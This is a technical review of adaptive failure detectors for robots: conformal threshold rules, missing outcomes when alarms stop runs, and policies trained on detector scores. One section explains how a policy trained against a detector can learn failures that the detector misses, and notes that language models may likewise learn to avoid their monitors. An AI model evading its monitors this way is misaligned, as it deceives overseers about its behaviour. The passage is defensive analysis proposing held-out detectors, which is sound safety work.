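Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, use each new result to correct the error rate. They designed their method for prediction ranges, such as a range for tomorrow's stock-market volatility. The method makes later ranges slightly wider when the true value falls outside the range and slightly narrower when it falls inside.

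The method was tested on 12 stocks, with a target of 90% of values inside the range. The share inside the range stayed close to this target over two-year windows. Without the correction, it was far from 90% for some stocks, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

Jadhav and colleagues apply the same idea to SFF, their detector that refits its last layer after every run. A false alarm takes the place of a value outside the range. After each successful run, the threshold τ changes as follows:

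- if the run triggered an alarm, τ rises by η(1 − α)
- if it didn't, τ falls by ηα

Here α is the target false-alarm rate and η is the step size. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, the threshold rises by 0.045 after a false alarm and falls by 0.005 after a successful run with no alarm. It therefore stays level on average when one successful run in ten triggers an alarm. Failed runs don't change it.

The long-run guarantee follows from adding up these steps. If N successes include F false alarms, then

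τ_end − τ_start = η(F − αN)

Dividing both sides by ηN gives the gap between the actual false-alarm rate and the target:

F/N − α = (τ_end − τ_start) / (ηN)

The scores stay between 0 and 1, so a threshold above 1 can only fall, because no run triggers an alarm, and a threshold below 0 can only rise, because every run does. The threshold therefore never moves more than 1 + η from where it started, and the false-alarm rate is within (1 + η)/(ηN) of the target. With η = 0.05, this is 21/N.

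This derivation makes no assumptions about the robot, its surroundings or the quality of the scores, so the bound holds even while the detector is learning. But the bound is loose until the robot has succeeded many times. After 100 successes, it only guarantees a false-alarm rate below 31%. After 1,000, it guarantees a rate between 7.9% and 12.1%, but a robot that succeeds 60% of the time needs about 1,700 runs to reach 1,000 successes. Gibbs and Candès argue that their similar bound can't be much tighter without assumptions about how good the starting value is.

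A larger step size η tightens the bound and helps the threshold follow changes, but it also makes the threshold move more in response to chance results. Reducing η to 0.005 makes the threshold steadier but loosens the bound to 201/N.

The threshold also rises much faster than it falls. Six false alarms in a row raise it from 0.40 to 0.67, but it takes 54 successful runs without an alarm to bring it back down. If developers install a smoother policy that lowers every score by 0.27, the detector may miss most failures for dozens of runs while the threshold comes down, although it gives no false alarms in that time.

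The threshold's movements can also help operators notice a change. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) uses a similar moving quantile, which rises as conditions shift and uncertainty grows. In SFF, a steady rise would mean that successful runs score higher than they used to.

### What the bound leaves open

The bound applies to the average over all successes, so the false-alarm rate can exceed it in a particular condition. If the rate is 5% over 900 successes in daylight and 55% over 100 successes in dim light, the overall rate is 10%, but the alarm is almost useless in dim light. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this kind of guarantee weaker because it holds only on average over the stream of data.

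The bound doesn't limit missed failures either. A detector with random scores would satisfy it, but at a 10% false-alarm rate would catch only about 10% of failures.

### Why failing runs must not move the threshold

If each correct alarm (one on a failing run) raised the threshold by 0.045, the next would be less likely, and the rule would hold alarms to 10% of all runs instead of 10% of successful runs.

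Suppose 40 of 100 runs fail. Limiting alarms to 10% of all runs allows ten alarms, so the detector can flag at most a quarter of the failures, even with no false alarms. Under the success-only rule, a 10% rate would give about six false alarms among the 60 successful runs, and the detector could still flag all 40 failures.

Jadhav and colleagues compared the two rules on the simulated tasks they had used to design SFF.

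| Runs that move the threshold | Failing runs with an alarm | Successful runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs only | 94.1% | 8.2% |
| All runs | 29.4% | 0.5% |

The rates in the second row are consistent with the arithmetic, since they would give alarms on about 10% of all runs if a third of the runs failed.

### False alarms and detections in simulation

With the success-only rule and a 10% target, SFF's false-alarm rate was between 8.2% and 8.9% on every set of simulated tasks. The rate for the researchers' version of SAFE, which had fixed thresholds, ranged from 8.2% to 23.2%. In the first 20 runs after a change, SFF's rate was 10–12%, so there was no burst of false alarms at that point.

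The exception was a combined change in lighting and objects, which raised SFF's false-alarm rate to 19–37%. The robot failed 45–78% of its runs under this change, leaving few successful runs for adjusting the threshold. A block of 60 runs with 78% failures has only about 13 successes, and at least six of them must trigger false alarms for the threshold to rise by 0.27.

Refitting may have raised the false-alarm rate. With the same threshold rule but no refitting, the same detector had a rate of 14–28%. When most new outcomes are failures, refitting the last layer probably raises the scores of successful runs too.

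Apart from these double changes, the rule kept false alarms at similar levels with and without refitting, but the share of failures caught differed. The table covers runs 21 to 60 after each change, and "frozen" means without refitting.

| Test set | False alarms, SFF | False alarms, frozen | Failures flagged, SFF | Failures flagged, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 | 10.0% | 10.3% | 79.9% | 58.0% |
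| LIBERO-Goal | 9.2% | 10.1% | 91.4% | 58.4% |
| LIBERO-Plus | 9.3% | 9.2% | 93.2% | 89.8% |
| Spatial, new seeds | 9.8% | 9.7% | 91.5% | 38.9% |
| Spatial, retrained policy | 9.1% | 9.6% | 96.5% | 66.6% |

The detection rates count alarms raised at any time before a run ends, which makes SFF's warnings look better than they are. On the last test set, SFF flagged far more failures than the frozen detector, but it ranked runs no better when both used only the early part of each run. This is probably because SFF's last layer can learn to raise the score as time passes, and failing runs last longer, so they trigger more alarms. Many of these alarms may therefore have come too late to help.

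### Limiting missed failures instead

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, limit the share of dangerous situations in which a warning system gives no alarm. They set the threshold using past dangerous situations instead of successful runs. In their driving example, software predicts where nearby cars will go and calculates how close the nearest one will come, with more weight on cars in the direction of travel. The system then compares this distance with those predicted in past dangerous situations.

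With 30 dangerous examples and a 5% limit on missed dangers, the system raises an alarm unless the new situation looks safer than all 30 examples. A dangerous situation from the same conditions has a 1 in 31 chance (about 3.2%) of looking that safe.

With too few examples, the system has to warn almost constantly to keep its guarantee. Luo and colleagues prove that, for rules based only on the order of the scores, the false-alarm rate is at least

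1 − (T + 1)ε

where T is the number of dangerous examples and ε is the permitted share of missed dangers. With nine examples and ε = 0.05, at least half of all safe situations trigger a warning.

In tests on recorded driving data, the share of missed dangers stayed below the limit. The false alarm rate was below 1% in many of the driving and robot-grasping set-ups.

The guarantee applies to each dangerous situation separately, so misses could still occur together, for example if a fleet of cars drove into the same fog. Luo and colleagues point out that this matters little to a driver who rarely comes close to a collision but may matter to a company with many cars. By their formula, a standard statistical guarantee for independent situations would require about 600 examples of dangerous situations to give 95% confidence in the same 5% limit.

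A limit on misses also loses its guarantee when conditions change. Luo and colleagues consider recalibration practical because most of their experiments used only about 50 dangerous examples. A robot that fails 40% of its runs produces 50 failures in about 125 runs, but one that fails 5% needs about 1,000 runs. A limit on missed failures therefore becomes harder to recalibrate as the policy improves, whereas successful runs become easier to collect.

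The two errors also tend to affect different people. After a false alarm, the operator has to check the robot and the business loses time. A missed failure can injure someone working beside the robot or damage a customer's goods. Limiting only false alarms therefore mainly benefits the people who run the robot, although people near it may care much more about missed failures.

When one operator looks after several robots, a false alarm from one can also harm the others. In ARMADA, robots wait in a queue for help, so an operator dealing with a false alarm may reach a failing robot too late.

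### Thresholds that depend on human feedback

A person can also define what counts as dangerous. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), the robot warns when its state is close enough to one that a person has flagged. The method limits the share of unsafe runs that get no warning. If 20% of runs become unsafe and at most 10% of those get no warning, at most 2% of all runs become unsafe without a warning. As with other conformal methods, a stricter limit can cause more false alarms.

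Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, present ConformalDAgger, which uses a person's corrections during a run. The robot predicts its next action and places an interval around it that should contain the action an expert would take. Whenever the expert demonstrates an action, the interval's width changes according to

new q = q + (γ / p)(err − α)

Here q is the distance from the predicted action to the edge of the interval, and γ is the step size. The error, err, is 1 if the expert's action was outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and α is the target share of expert actions outside it. The probability that the expert responds at that time step is p, and dividing by p makes up for the missing responses. If the expert responds at one time step in ten, each response counts ten times as much.

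The robot asks for help when its interval exceeds a fixed size, so feedback changes the measure of uncertainty but not the threshold. In SFF, successful runs change the threshold.

In a simulated test, a robot learned to carry a cup to an expert's preferred spot. When the expert later switched to another spot, ConformalDAgger immediately raised the share of steps with expert feedback from about 20% to about 60%. EnsembleDAgger, an older method that relies partly on disagreement between copies of the policy, stayed near 30%. After retraining, ConformalDAgger's policy was also closer to the expert's new behaviour. When the expert's preference stayed the same, or only the robot's starting position changed, ConformalDAgger did about as well as the older methods.

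On a real arm, the expert first taught the robot to wipe a marker line off a whiteboard with straight strokes, then switched to a zigzag. With ConformalDAgger, the robot asked for more help after the switch, and the retrained policy produced a clearer zigzag than EnsembleDAgger's. The robot's paths were compared only visually, without a numerical score.

ConformalDAgger guarantees only that the long-run share of expert actions outside the interval approaches the target. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real robot tasks are limited in length, and their method also resets the interval at the start of each episode. In the simulated test, this share peaked at 40% after the expert changed, then settled near 20%.

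The guarantee also concerns agreement with the expert rather than task success. A robot that still uses straight strokes may clean the board well. ConformalDAgger is therefore best suited to cases where the expert's wishes have changed. Developers also have to know how often people will step in without being asked. The researchers set this probability at 20%, but real operators probably step in more often when something looks wrong.

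ARMADA uses human feedback to move the threshold. Its score measures how far a run departs from the closest human demonstration, and its threshold is a percentile of the scores of successful runs. The percentile changes by a fixed amount after every missed failure and every false alarm. A missed failure should lower the threshold and a false alarm should raise it, but the paper describes the reverse, presumably by mistake.

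There is no guarantee for either kind of error. Because the two steps are the same size, the threshold should settle where misses and false alarms are equally common. The table gives a hypothetical example with five of each in every 100 runs.

| Failing runs per 100 | Share of failures missed | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 of 50, or 10% | 5 of 50, or 10% |
| 10 | 5 of 10, or 50% | 5 of 90, or 5.6% |

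As the policy improves, the detector could therefore miss a larger share of the remaining failures under the same rule. Using different step sizes for misses and false alarms would change the balance between the two, but developers would have to adjust the step sizes as the failure rate changed.

ARMADA's accuracy averaged nearly 95% across four real tasks, where accuracy is the mean of the detection rate and the share of successful runs without an alarm. In a separate comparison, it was 94.5% for pouring marbles into a bowl but only 80.2% for hanging up a mug. These two results are too low to be part of that four-task average, so they must come from different runs.

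None of these results show whether moving the threshold helped, because the researchers didn't compare the adjusted threshold with one that had never moved in response to errors. They fixed the threshold after 30 calibration runs in each round, then tested it on another 30 runs with matched starting positions.

| Method | What changes | Feedback | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFF | The threshold | Whether each run succeeded | The long-run false-alarm rate |
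| Luo and colleagues | Nothing until recalibration | Examples of dangerous situations | Missed dangers, if conditions stay the same |
| ConformalDAgger | The size of the interval | The expert's action at some steps | The long-run share of expert actions outside the interval |
| ARMADA | The threshold | Missed failures and false alarms | Neither error |

### Changing the score as well as the threshold

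AdaptNC, which Tumu, Singh and Mangharam introduced in 2026, changes both the score and the threshold during use, so it can also change the ranking. Jadhav and colleagues say it adapts the nonconformity score, a measure of how unusual something is, using a replay buffer of past examples.

To see what changing the score can add, suppose a detector gives equal weight to how unusual the camera image and the force on the gripper are. In dim light, even successful runs produce unusual images.

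| Run | Image | Force | Score with equal weights | Score with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Failure | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

With equal weights, any threshold that catches the failure also gives a false alarm on the success. Giving more weight to force makes the failure score higher than the success, but the threshold then has to change too. An old threshold of 0.60 would miss the failure under either score, while 0.45 would separate the two runs under the new score. Keeping past runs could help, because developers can rescore them and set a threshold that matches the new score.

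SFF also changes both, but it keeps no past runs to score again. After each refit, the threshold moves only if the run succeeded, and then by only one step. If refitting shifts the scores a long way, the threshold will take further successful runs to adjust. Jadhav and colleagues didn't compare SFF with AdaptNC, so it is unclear how much a replay buffer would help.

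## What goes wrong when the detector shapes its own data or the policy it watches?

If the robot stops at every alarm, nobody learns whether the stopped runs would have failed, and the detector's next update lacks those outcomes. When developers use the detector's risk score to train the policy, the detector acts as a reward model, and the policy may learn to lower the score without failing less often.

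### When an alarm hides the outcome

Suppose a robot would fail 30 of 100 runs if nobody interfered. The detector raises an alarm on 24 of these 30 runs and on 7 of the 70 that would succeed, and every alarm stops the run. Developers know the outcomes of only 69 runs (6 failures and 63 successes), and their statistics depend on how they record the 31 stopped runs.

| How developers record the 31 stopped runs | Failure rate | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
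|---|---|---|---|
| With their true outcomes, if these were known | 30% | 7 of 70, or 10% | 24 of 30, or 80% |
| Not at all | 6 of 69, or 9% | 0 of 63 | 0 of 6 |
| As failures | 37 of 100, or 37% | 0 of 63 | 31 of 37, or 84% |
| As successes, because a person took over and finished the task | 6 of 100, or 6% | 31 of 94, or 33% | 0 of 6 |

Leaving out the stopped runs makes the robot look much more reliable than it is. Counting them as failures makes it look less reliable than it is and hides every false alarm. In the last row, the correct alarms are counted as false alarms because the person's rescue turned 24 would-be failures into successes.

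If developers leave out the stopped runs when they refit the detector, the only failures left in the data are the ones it missed. Suppose the 24 caught failures were dropped blocks and the 6 missed ones were blocks put in the wrong place. A detector retrained from scratch on the 69 finished runs would have no examples of dropped blocks, so it might stop catching them.

If developers count the stopped runs as failures, they keep the 24 useful examples but mislabel seven successes. The detector had already flagged these seven as failures, and refitting it on the wrong labels raises their scores further.

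### A threshold that can only fall

Stopping the run at every alarm would also break SFF's threshold rule, which raises the threshold after a successful run with an alarm and lowers it slightly after a successful run without one. No run with an alarm could then succeed, so the threshold would never rise, and each successful run would lower it a little more.

The table shows how this could develop for an invented detector. The peak scores of runs that would succeed are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each finished success lowers the threshold by 0.005, as in the earlier example with a 10% target. The figures in the second column are averages and include runs that would have succeeded if an alarm had not stopped them.

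| Finished successes | Runs that would have succeeded | Threshold | True false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 10% |
| 20 | 24 | 0.80 | 20% |
| 80 | 118 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 160 | 439 | 0.10 | 90% |

The recorded false-alarm rate stays at 0% throughout. This is within the rule's long-run bound, because the threshold can fall only 180 times before every run triggers an alarm, and with 180 finished successes the bound allows the recorded rate to differ from the target by almost 12 percentage points.

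Counting the stopped runs as failures has the same result, since failures don't move the threshold. Counting them all as successes causes the opposite problem, because correct alarms then also raise the threshold, which makes later alarms rarer.

All of this is inferred from the rule rather than measured. In Jadhav and colleagues' experiments, alarms never stop a run, so every threshold update uses the true outcome.

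### The same problem in courts and banks

Lakkaraju and colleagues studied missing outcomes of this kind in 2017 under the name "selective labels". Their main example, explained in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), is bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody can find out whether that person would have missed the trial or committed another crime. A model trained to predict these outcomes can learn only from released defendants. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) describes the same problem in lending, where banks never see whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

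A robot that stops at alarms is closest to the setting in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), where the model accepts a case if its score passes a threshold and the outcome becomes known only for accepted cases. The paper calls training on accepted cases alone a naive solution. Each new version of the model also accepts different cases, so every update changes the data for the next one.

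According to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), Lakkaraju and colleagues relied on courts assigning cases to judges almost at random and on some judges releasing more defendants than others. The lenient judges' cases include outcomes that the strict judges' decisions would have hidden.

A company with many robots could copy this by giving its robots different thresholds at random. If half of them stop at a score of 0.5 and the other half at 0.7, the company can learn from the second half how runs that peak between 0.5 and 0.7 end. It still won't know how runs that go above 0.7 would have ended, because all the robots stop by then.

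### Letting some alarmed runs finish

The most direct remedy is to let some runs continue after an alarm, chosen at random, wherever a failure would do little harm. Developers then give each finished run a weight of

1 / (probability that a run like this one was allowed to finish)

This method is called inverse-propensity weighting. If half of the alarmed runs continue, on average 12 of the 24 failures and 3.5 of the 7 successes in the example will finish. Each of these runs counts twice, which restores the totals of 24 and 7. Runs without an alarm always finish, so their weight is 1.

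The threshold rule needs the same correction. Let p be the chance that an alarmed run continues, α the target false-alarm rate and f the true rate. Without weighting, the threshold stops drifting when its average rise equals its average fall:

p · f · (1 − α) = (1 − f) · α

This gives

f = α / (α + p(1 − α))

| Alarmed runs that continue | True false-alarm rate at a 10% target, without weighting |
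|---|---|
| All | 10% |
| Half | 18% |
| One in four | 31% |
| One in ten | 53% |
| None | 100% |

Dividing each rise by p removes this error on average, but it makes the threshold rise in larger jumps. If one alarmed run in ten continues, a single observed false alarm raises the threshold by 0.45 instead of 0.045. It then takes 90 successes without an alarm to bring the threshold back down, and the detector may miss many failures while it is too high.

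Developers also get information slowly. At a rate of one in ten, the robot in the example lets about 2.4 failures go ahead in every 100 runs, but developers see only 0.7 false alarms, so they would need about 1,400 runs to see ten of them.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out two conditions for recovering the missing information exactly. First, among cases with the same recorded characteristics, whether an outcome is missing must not depend on what the outcome would have been. Second, every kind of case must have a real chance of being observed.

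A robot can meet the first condition more easily than a court can. Judges may notice things in the courtroom that aren't recorded in the data, but a robot can choose which alarmed runs continue with a random number generator, whose output doesn't depend on the run. This advantage disappears if an operator chooses instead. Suppose the operator lets 10 of the 31 alarmed runs continue because they look fine, and 6 of these succeed. Weighting each success by 3.1 gives an estimate of about 19 false alarms, although there were only 7.

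The second condition conflicts with safety, because an arm carrying boiling water shouldn't continue after an alarm just to collect data. If runs of that kind never finish, no weighting can make up for the missing data. Developers may be able to estimate the false-alarm rate when the arm carries foam blocks in a fenced-off area, but they can't assume the same rate holds for boiling water.

### Asking people what would have happened

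People can also judge the stopped runs afterwards. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for missing outcomes often fail, even when the data include everything relevant. They propose using experts' judgements where the experts are consistent. If experts regularly reject a certain kind of case, De-Arteaga et al. assume that it would have turned out badly and label it that way.

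Three people could watch the recording of each stopped robot run and predict whether it would have failed. If all three agree, developers would label the run with their prediction. Otherwise, they would leave it out. This adds no further risk, so it suits runs that can't safely continue.

Because the recording ends at the alarm, reviewers who agree with the alarm may still be wrong. A tilted block that looks about to fall, for example, might have settled into place. Reviewers who know that an alarm went off may also be quicker to expect a failure. Developers can reduce this bias by mixing in recordings of runs without an alarm, cut off at similar moments. To estimate how often reviewers are right, developers can compare the reviewers' judgments with the outcomes of alarmed runs that were allowed to finish.

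### Tests with wrong, missing and late outcomes

Jadhav and colleagues tested how much SFF's ranking depends on good outcome records. They replayed their recorded runs and changed what the detector's last layer learned about each outcome. In the stopping tests, each run had a 50% chance of continuing after its first alarm. If it stopped, the last layer received no outcome from it. The table gives the change in AUROC compared with ordinary SFF.

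| Change to the outcomes | Five simulated test sets | Real arms |
|---|---|---|
| 10% wrong | −0.020 to −0.005 | −0.014 |
| 20% wrong | −0.038 to −0.006 | −0.036 |
| 50% missing | −0.022 to +0.003 | −0.060 |
| All five runs late | −0.008 to +0.006 | −0.021 |
| Half of alarmed runs stopped, the rest given a weight of 2 | −0.019 to +0.002 | Not tested |
| Half of alarmed runs stopped, no weighting | −0.004 to +0.006 | Not tested |

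In simulation, wrong outcomes did more harm than missing or late ones. When 20% of outcomes were wrong, SFF lost all of its advantage over the frozen detector on two of the four sets where it had one. On the real arms, where there were only a few dozen outcomes after each change, losing half of them cut SFF's average gain of 0.121 by about half.

These results suggest that leaving out a stopped run is safer than guessing how it would have ended, at least when outcomes are plentiful. But the wrong labels in the test were random. If developers count every stopped run as a failure, they mislabel only high-scoring runs that would have succeeded, which could harm the ranking more than the same number of random errors.

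Stopping half of the alarmed runs hardly affected the ranking, and weighting didn't help. This may be because the other half still provided many examples of failures. Weighting corrects the balance of the data but also makes the last layer depend more heavily on fewer runs.

The stopping tests do not show how altered outcomes would affect the falling threshold, because only the last layer received them and the threshold still moved according to the true outcomes. The tests also leave out the most likely arrangement on a working robot, in which every alarm stops the run. Jadhav and colleagues used one random seed for these checks and planned them after seeing their main results.

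### A score that sorts the robot's actions

The other loop begins when developers train the policy on the detector's score. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) does something close to this with a VLA of the same name from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. It trains a value function, a network that predicts from the camera images and the instruction how the run will go. The value is minus the number of steps remaining if the run is heading for success, and a large negative number if it is heading for failure. The value function therefore works much like a failure detector, and it learns from the same kind of label, the outcome of each run.

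The policy doesn't receive this value as a reward. The method uses it to work out whether each recorded action helped, by calculating the action's advantage:

advantage = rewards over the next N steps + value after those steps − value now

The robot receives a reward of −1 for each step before the end. Suppose the value function predicts that 100 steps remain and, ten steps later, that 85 remain. The advantage is −10 − 85 + 100 = 5, because the robot made 15 steps' worth of progress in ten. If it instead drops a cup and the prediction rises to 130 steps, the advantage is −10 − 130 + 100 = −40.

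Actions whose advantage exceeds a threshold for the task get the label "positive", and the others get "negative". Corrections by a human operator always get "positive". The policy then trains on all the actions, with their labels as an extra input. When the robot is working, the policy always receives the label "positive", so it produces the kind of action that had a high advantage according to the value function.

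Each round has three steps.

1. The robot performs the task, sometimes with an operator correcting it, and people label each run as a success or a failure.
2. Developers refit the value function on all the data for the task so far, starting from its original pre-trained weights.
3. They use it to label the actions again and retrain the policy, which also starts from its pre-trained weights.

Amin and colleagues found that restarting both models in every round helped prevent drift. Wolf and colleagues likewise got their best results in RLHF by pooling the data and restarting the policy.

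The design also limits how far the policy can exploit the value function. Every positive action gets the same label, so a badly overrated action counts no more than one that barely passes the threshold. The policy learns from recorded actions instead of searching for actions that score highly, and if an overrated action leads to failures, the next refit includes those failures. The policy can still repeat bad actions for a round if the value function labelled them as positive.

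The conference version of *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026) reports that learning from the robot's own runs more than doubled the policy's successful runs per hour for espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved its failure rate. In a separate test, the policy at first often folded T-shirts with the collar the wrong way, but after two rounds of 600 runs each, it succeeded 97% of the time. But the number of boxes assembled per hour fell after the first round before rising sharply in the second.

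Human annotators judged success in these tests, so a policy that had only learned to get high scores from the value function would not have done well. The results are good evidence that the value function was accurate enough to train on for two rounds.

Amin and colleagues don't show whether the value function would still give reliable warnings after policy training. The main text illustrates it with plots of a successful laundry run and a failed attempt to fetch a water filter from a fridge, but gives no accuracy figures from before or after that training. The value function is also a round behind the final policy, because it is last refit on runs by earlier policies, before the final policy is trained. This doesn't matter to Amin and colleagues, since the robot doesn't use the value function while working, but it would matter to anyone who wanted to use it as an alarm.

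### A detector that ends training runs early

*ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a failure detector to speed up training. The detector monitors only the policy's planned actions. A VLA usually plans several actions at a time and replans before finishing them. The detector measures the average squared difference between the old and new plans where they overlap, and the size of the movements in the new plan. For example, if the old plan has values of 0.2 and 0.3 for two future steps and the new plan has 0.4 and 0.3, the average squared difference is (0.04 + 0)/2 = 0.02. A small recurrent network turns these two measurements, the elapsed time and the task description into a probability of failure.

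In simulation, ActProbe averaged an AUROC of 0.758 in the first quarter of a run, compared with about 0.71 for the better version of SAFE. If that means a quarter of each run's length, the 0.758 may overstate how well ActProbe detects failures early, because failing runs tend to last longer. On a real humanoid robot, ActProbe was right in only 11 of 24 runs, though SAFE was right in just 5.

Huang and colleagues then used ActProbe while training GR00T, a VLA, with reinforcement learning on one simulated task involving a bottle of salad dressing. The policy gets a reward only if it completes the task, and a failing run normally continues for 240 steps. If ActProbe indicates that failure is likely, training can end the run after about 50 steps and start another.

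Training with ActProbe reached the standard schedule's final success rate with 2.9 times fewer simulated steps. Part of this gain comes from starting a new run as soon as a simulation succeeds, which doesn't depend on the detector. In the standard schedule, a simulation that succeeds early sits idle until the time limit. Huang and colleagues also tested immediate restarts alone, but the 2.9 figure compares the full method with the standard schedule. The experiment covered one task with three random seeds.

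ActProbe's score influences what the policy learns even though it isn't part of the reward, because a run that the detector stops early receives no reward. Suppose two ways of picking up the bottle would each succeed 80% of the time without the detector. The detector stops 5% of runs that use the first way and 40% of those that use the second, which involves larger corrections, and it is as likely to stop runs that would have succeeded as runs that would have failed. The average rewards are then 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 and 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so training favours the first way even though both work equally well. If the detector stopped only runs that were going to fail, the policy would lose no reward.

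Huang and colleagues retrain the detector from scratch at every training step to keep up with the changing policy. They train it on up to 400 recent finished runs and 200 fixed runs by the original policy, which ensure that it always has some failures to learn from. They also reset the threshold each time to 0.02 above the 95th percentile of current successful runs' scores.

This rule could lower the threshold in much the same way as SFF's, because the detector stops the highest-scoring runs before they can succeed. If the peak scores of runs that would otherwise succeed were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and only finished runs counted, a threshold of 0.95 would fall to 0.92, then 0.90, and eventually settle at 0.40. The detector would then stop 60% of those runs. The threshold probably didn't fall this far, since the policy reached the usual success rate. The fixed runs may have helped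 prevent it, and the "spare (cut) ratio" setting, which Huang and colleagues don't explain, may mean that some flagged runs continued.

The paper reports no accuracy figures for the detector during or after this training, so the experiment shows that the score helped save time, but not how well it still predicted failures.

| | π∗0.6 | ActProbe |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the score in training | Labels recorded actions as positive or negative | Ends runs that look likely to fail |
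| When developers refit the scoring model | Once per round, from its pre-trained weights | At every training step, from scratch |
| Evidence that the policy improved | Success judged by people on real robots | Success in simulation on one task |
| Evidence that the score stayed accurate | Example plots | None reported |

### Keeping one detector out of training

A policy trained on a detector's score can trigger fewer alarms by failing less often or by failing in ways the detector misses. Even if the policy has no tendency to hide failures, training on the score mainly removes the failures the detector catches. The table gives invented figures for 1,000 runs. The robot fails 84 times in each of the two cases after training.

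| | Failures the detector catches | Failures it misses | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 240 | 60 | 80% |
| After training on the detector's score | 24 | 60 | 29% |
| After training on true outcomes | 67 | 17 | 80% |

Training the policy on the detector's score reduces correct alarms by 90% but failures by only 72%, so the robot looks safer than it is. Most of the remaining failures now come without a warning. This is a form of overoptimisation, and recalibration can't fix it if the remaining failures score no higher than successes.

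Language models raise the same concern, because a model trained to satisfy its monitor may learn to avoid detection instead of behaving better.

Developers can protect the alarm by using two detectors, one for training the policy and another only for warnings. They would have to keep the second detector's score out of the reward, the action labels, the decision to end training runs and the choice between policies. If a team trains 20 versions of a policy and releases the one with the fewest alarms, it has selected for failures the detector misses as well as for good behaviour.

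The second detector also has to make different mistakes from the first. If each misses 20% of failures and their misses are unrelated, only 4% of failures get past both. But if they use the same internal features and were trained on the same runs, they may miss nearly the same 20%, and a policy that has learned to get past one will probably get past the other. A detector that uses the VLA's features might therefore be better paired with one that uses the force on the gripper than with a copy of itself trained from a new random seed.

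The drawback of keeping the second detector separate is that the policy can't learn from its scores. If only that detector detects a slipping grip as it begins, its score could show exactly which movement to change, while the outcome of the run shows only that something went wrong. Without that score, the robot may need more runs, and more failures, to learn the same correction. Reserving some labelled runs for the second detector also leaves fewer for training. In a round of 960 box-assembly runs, the number Amin and colleagues collected, setting aside 10% would remove 96.

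Developers can limit this drawback by withholding only the second detector's scores from the policy's training. People can still label the outcomes of the runs it scores, and the policy can train on those labels. Developers can also keep refitting the second detector as the policy changes, since this doesn't put its scores into the policy's training. But if its alarms stop runs, its own data will lack the outcomes of those runs, so some flagged runs have to be allowed to finish or go to human reviewers.

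## How can an update be checked before people rely on the signal again?

An operator who hears an alarm wants to know how likely the run is to fail. This probability is the alarm's predictive value, and it depends on the policy as well as the detector:

predictive value = d·r / (d·r + f·(1 − r))

Here d is the detection rate, f is the false-alarm rate and r is the share of runs that fail. The table applies the formula to an invented detector with a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, before and after a policy update.

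| Per 1,000 runs | Old policy fails in 40% | New policy fails in 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 320 | 40 |
| False alarms | 60 | 95 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 84% | 30% |
| Share of runs without an alarm that fail | 13% | 1% |

The detector is the same in both columns, but the share of alarms that are correct falls from 84% to about 30%. An operator who stops the robot at every alarm will mostly interrupt good runs, and one who ignores the alarms will miss 40 real warnings. To get back to 84% at the same detection rate, developers would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.8%. Setting a conformal threshold that strict takes at least 124 successful runs, and the detector would miss more failures at the higher threshold.

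The share of alarms that are right can change with the robot's surroundings as well as with its policy. On one set of simulated tasks used by Jadhav and colleagues, the policy failed in 12% of runs under ordinary conditions and in 53% when the lighting and the objects both changed. If the invented detector kept its error rates, 52% of its alarms would be right under ordinary conditions and 90% under the changed ones.

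A reward model that filters answers has the same problem. Suppose its cut-off hides 80% of bad answers and 10% of good ones. Once only 5% of the policy's answers are bad, most of the hidden answers are good.

### Why a better average can hide new errors

A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. For a reward model, it could be a pair of answers that only the old version ranks the way people do. For a detector, it could be a failing run that only the old version catches, or a successful run that only the new version flags as a failure.

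Suppose an update raises the number of failures caught from 80 to 85 in the same 100 failing runs.

| | New version catches it | New version misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Old version caught it | 70 | 10 |
| Old version missed it | 15 | 5 |

The update fixed 15 misses and introduced 10 new ones. If all 10 involve spilled liquids, which the old detector always caught, an operator who learned to leave the robot unsupervised around liquids is worse off.

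Retraining can cause many flips even if nothing else changes. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, trained the same small image-recognition network twice on the same data. The two versions had error rates of 30.24% and 30.29%, but on 6.44% of all test images the second was wrong where the first had been right (a negative flip). Replacing the small network with a larger one lowered the error rate to 25.85% but still caused negative flips on 4.89% of images. The larger network therefore corrected errors on about 9.3% of images and introduced new ones on about 4.9%, while the overall error rate shows only the net improvement of about 4.4 percentage points.

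Language models show the same pattern in real releases. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared successive versions of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, version 0.3 of Mistral's model was 12.7 percentage points more accurate than version 0.2. But it failed 132 (23.6%) of the 559 problems that version 0.2 had solved.

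This figure isn't comparable with those of Yan and colleagues, because Sheng and Lu divide by the number of previously correct answers instead of by all test cases. The 132 flips are about 10% of all 1,319 problems.

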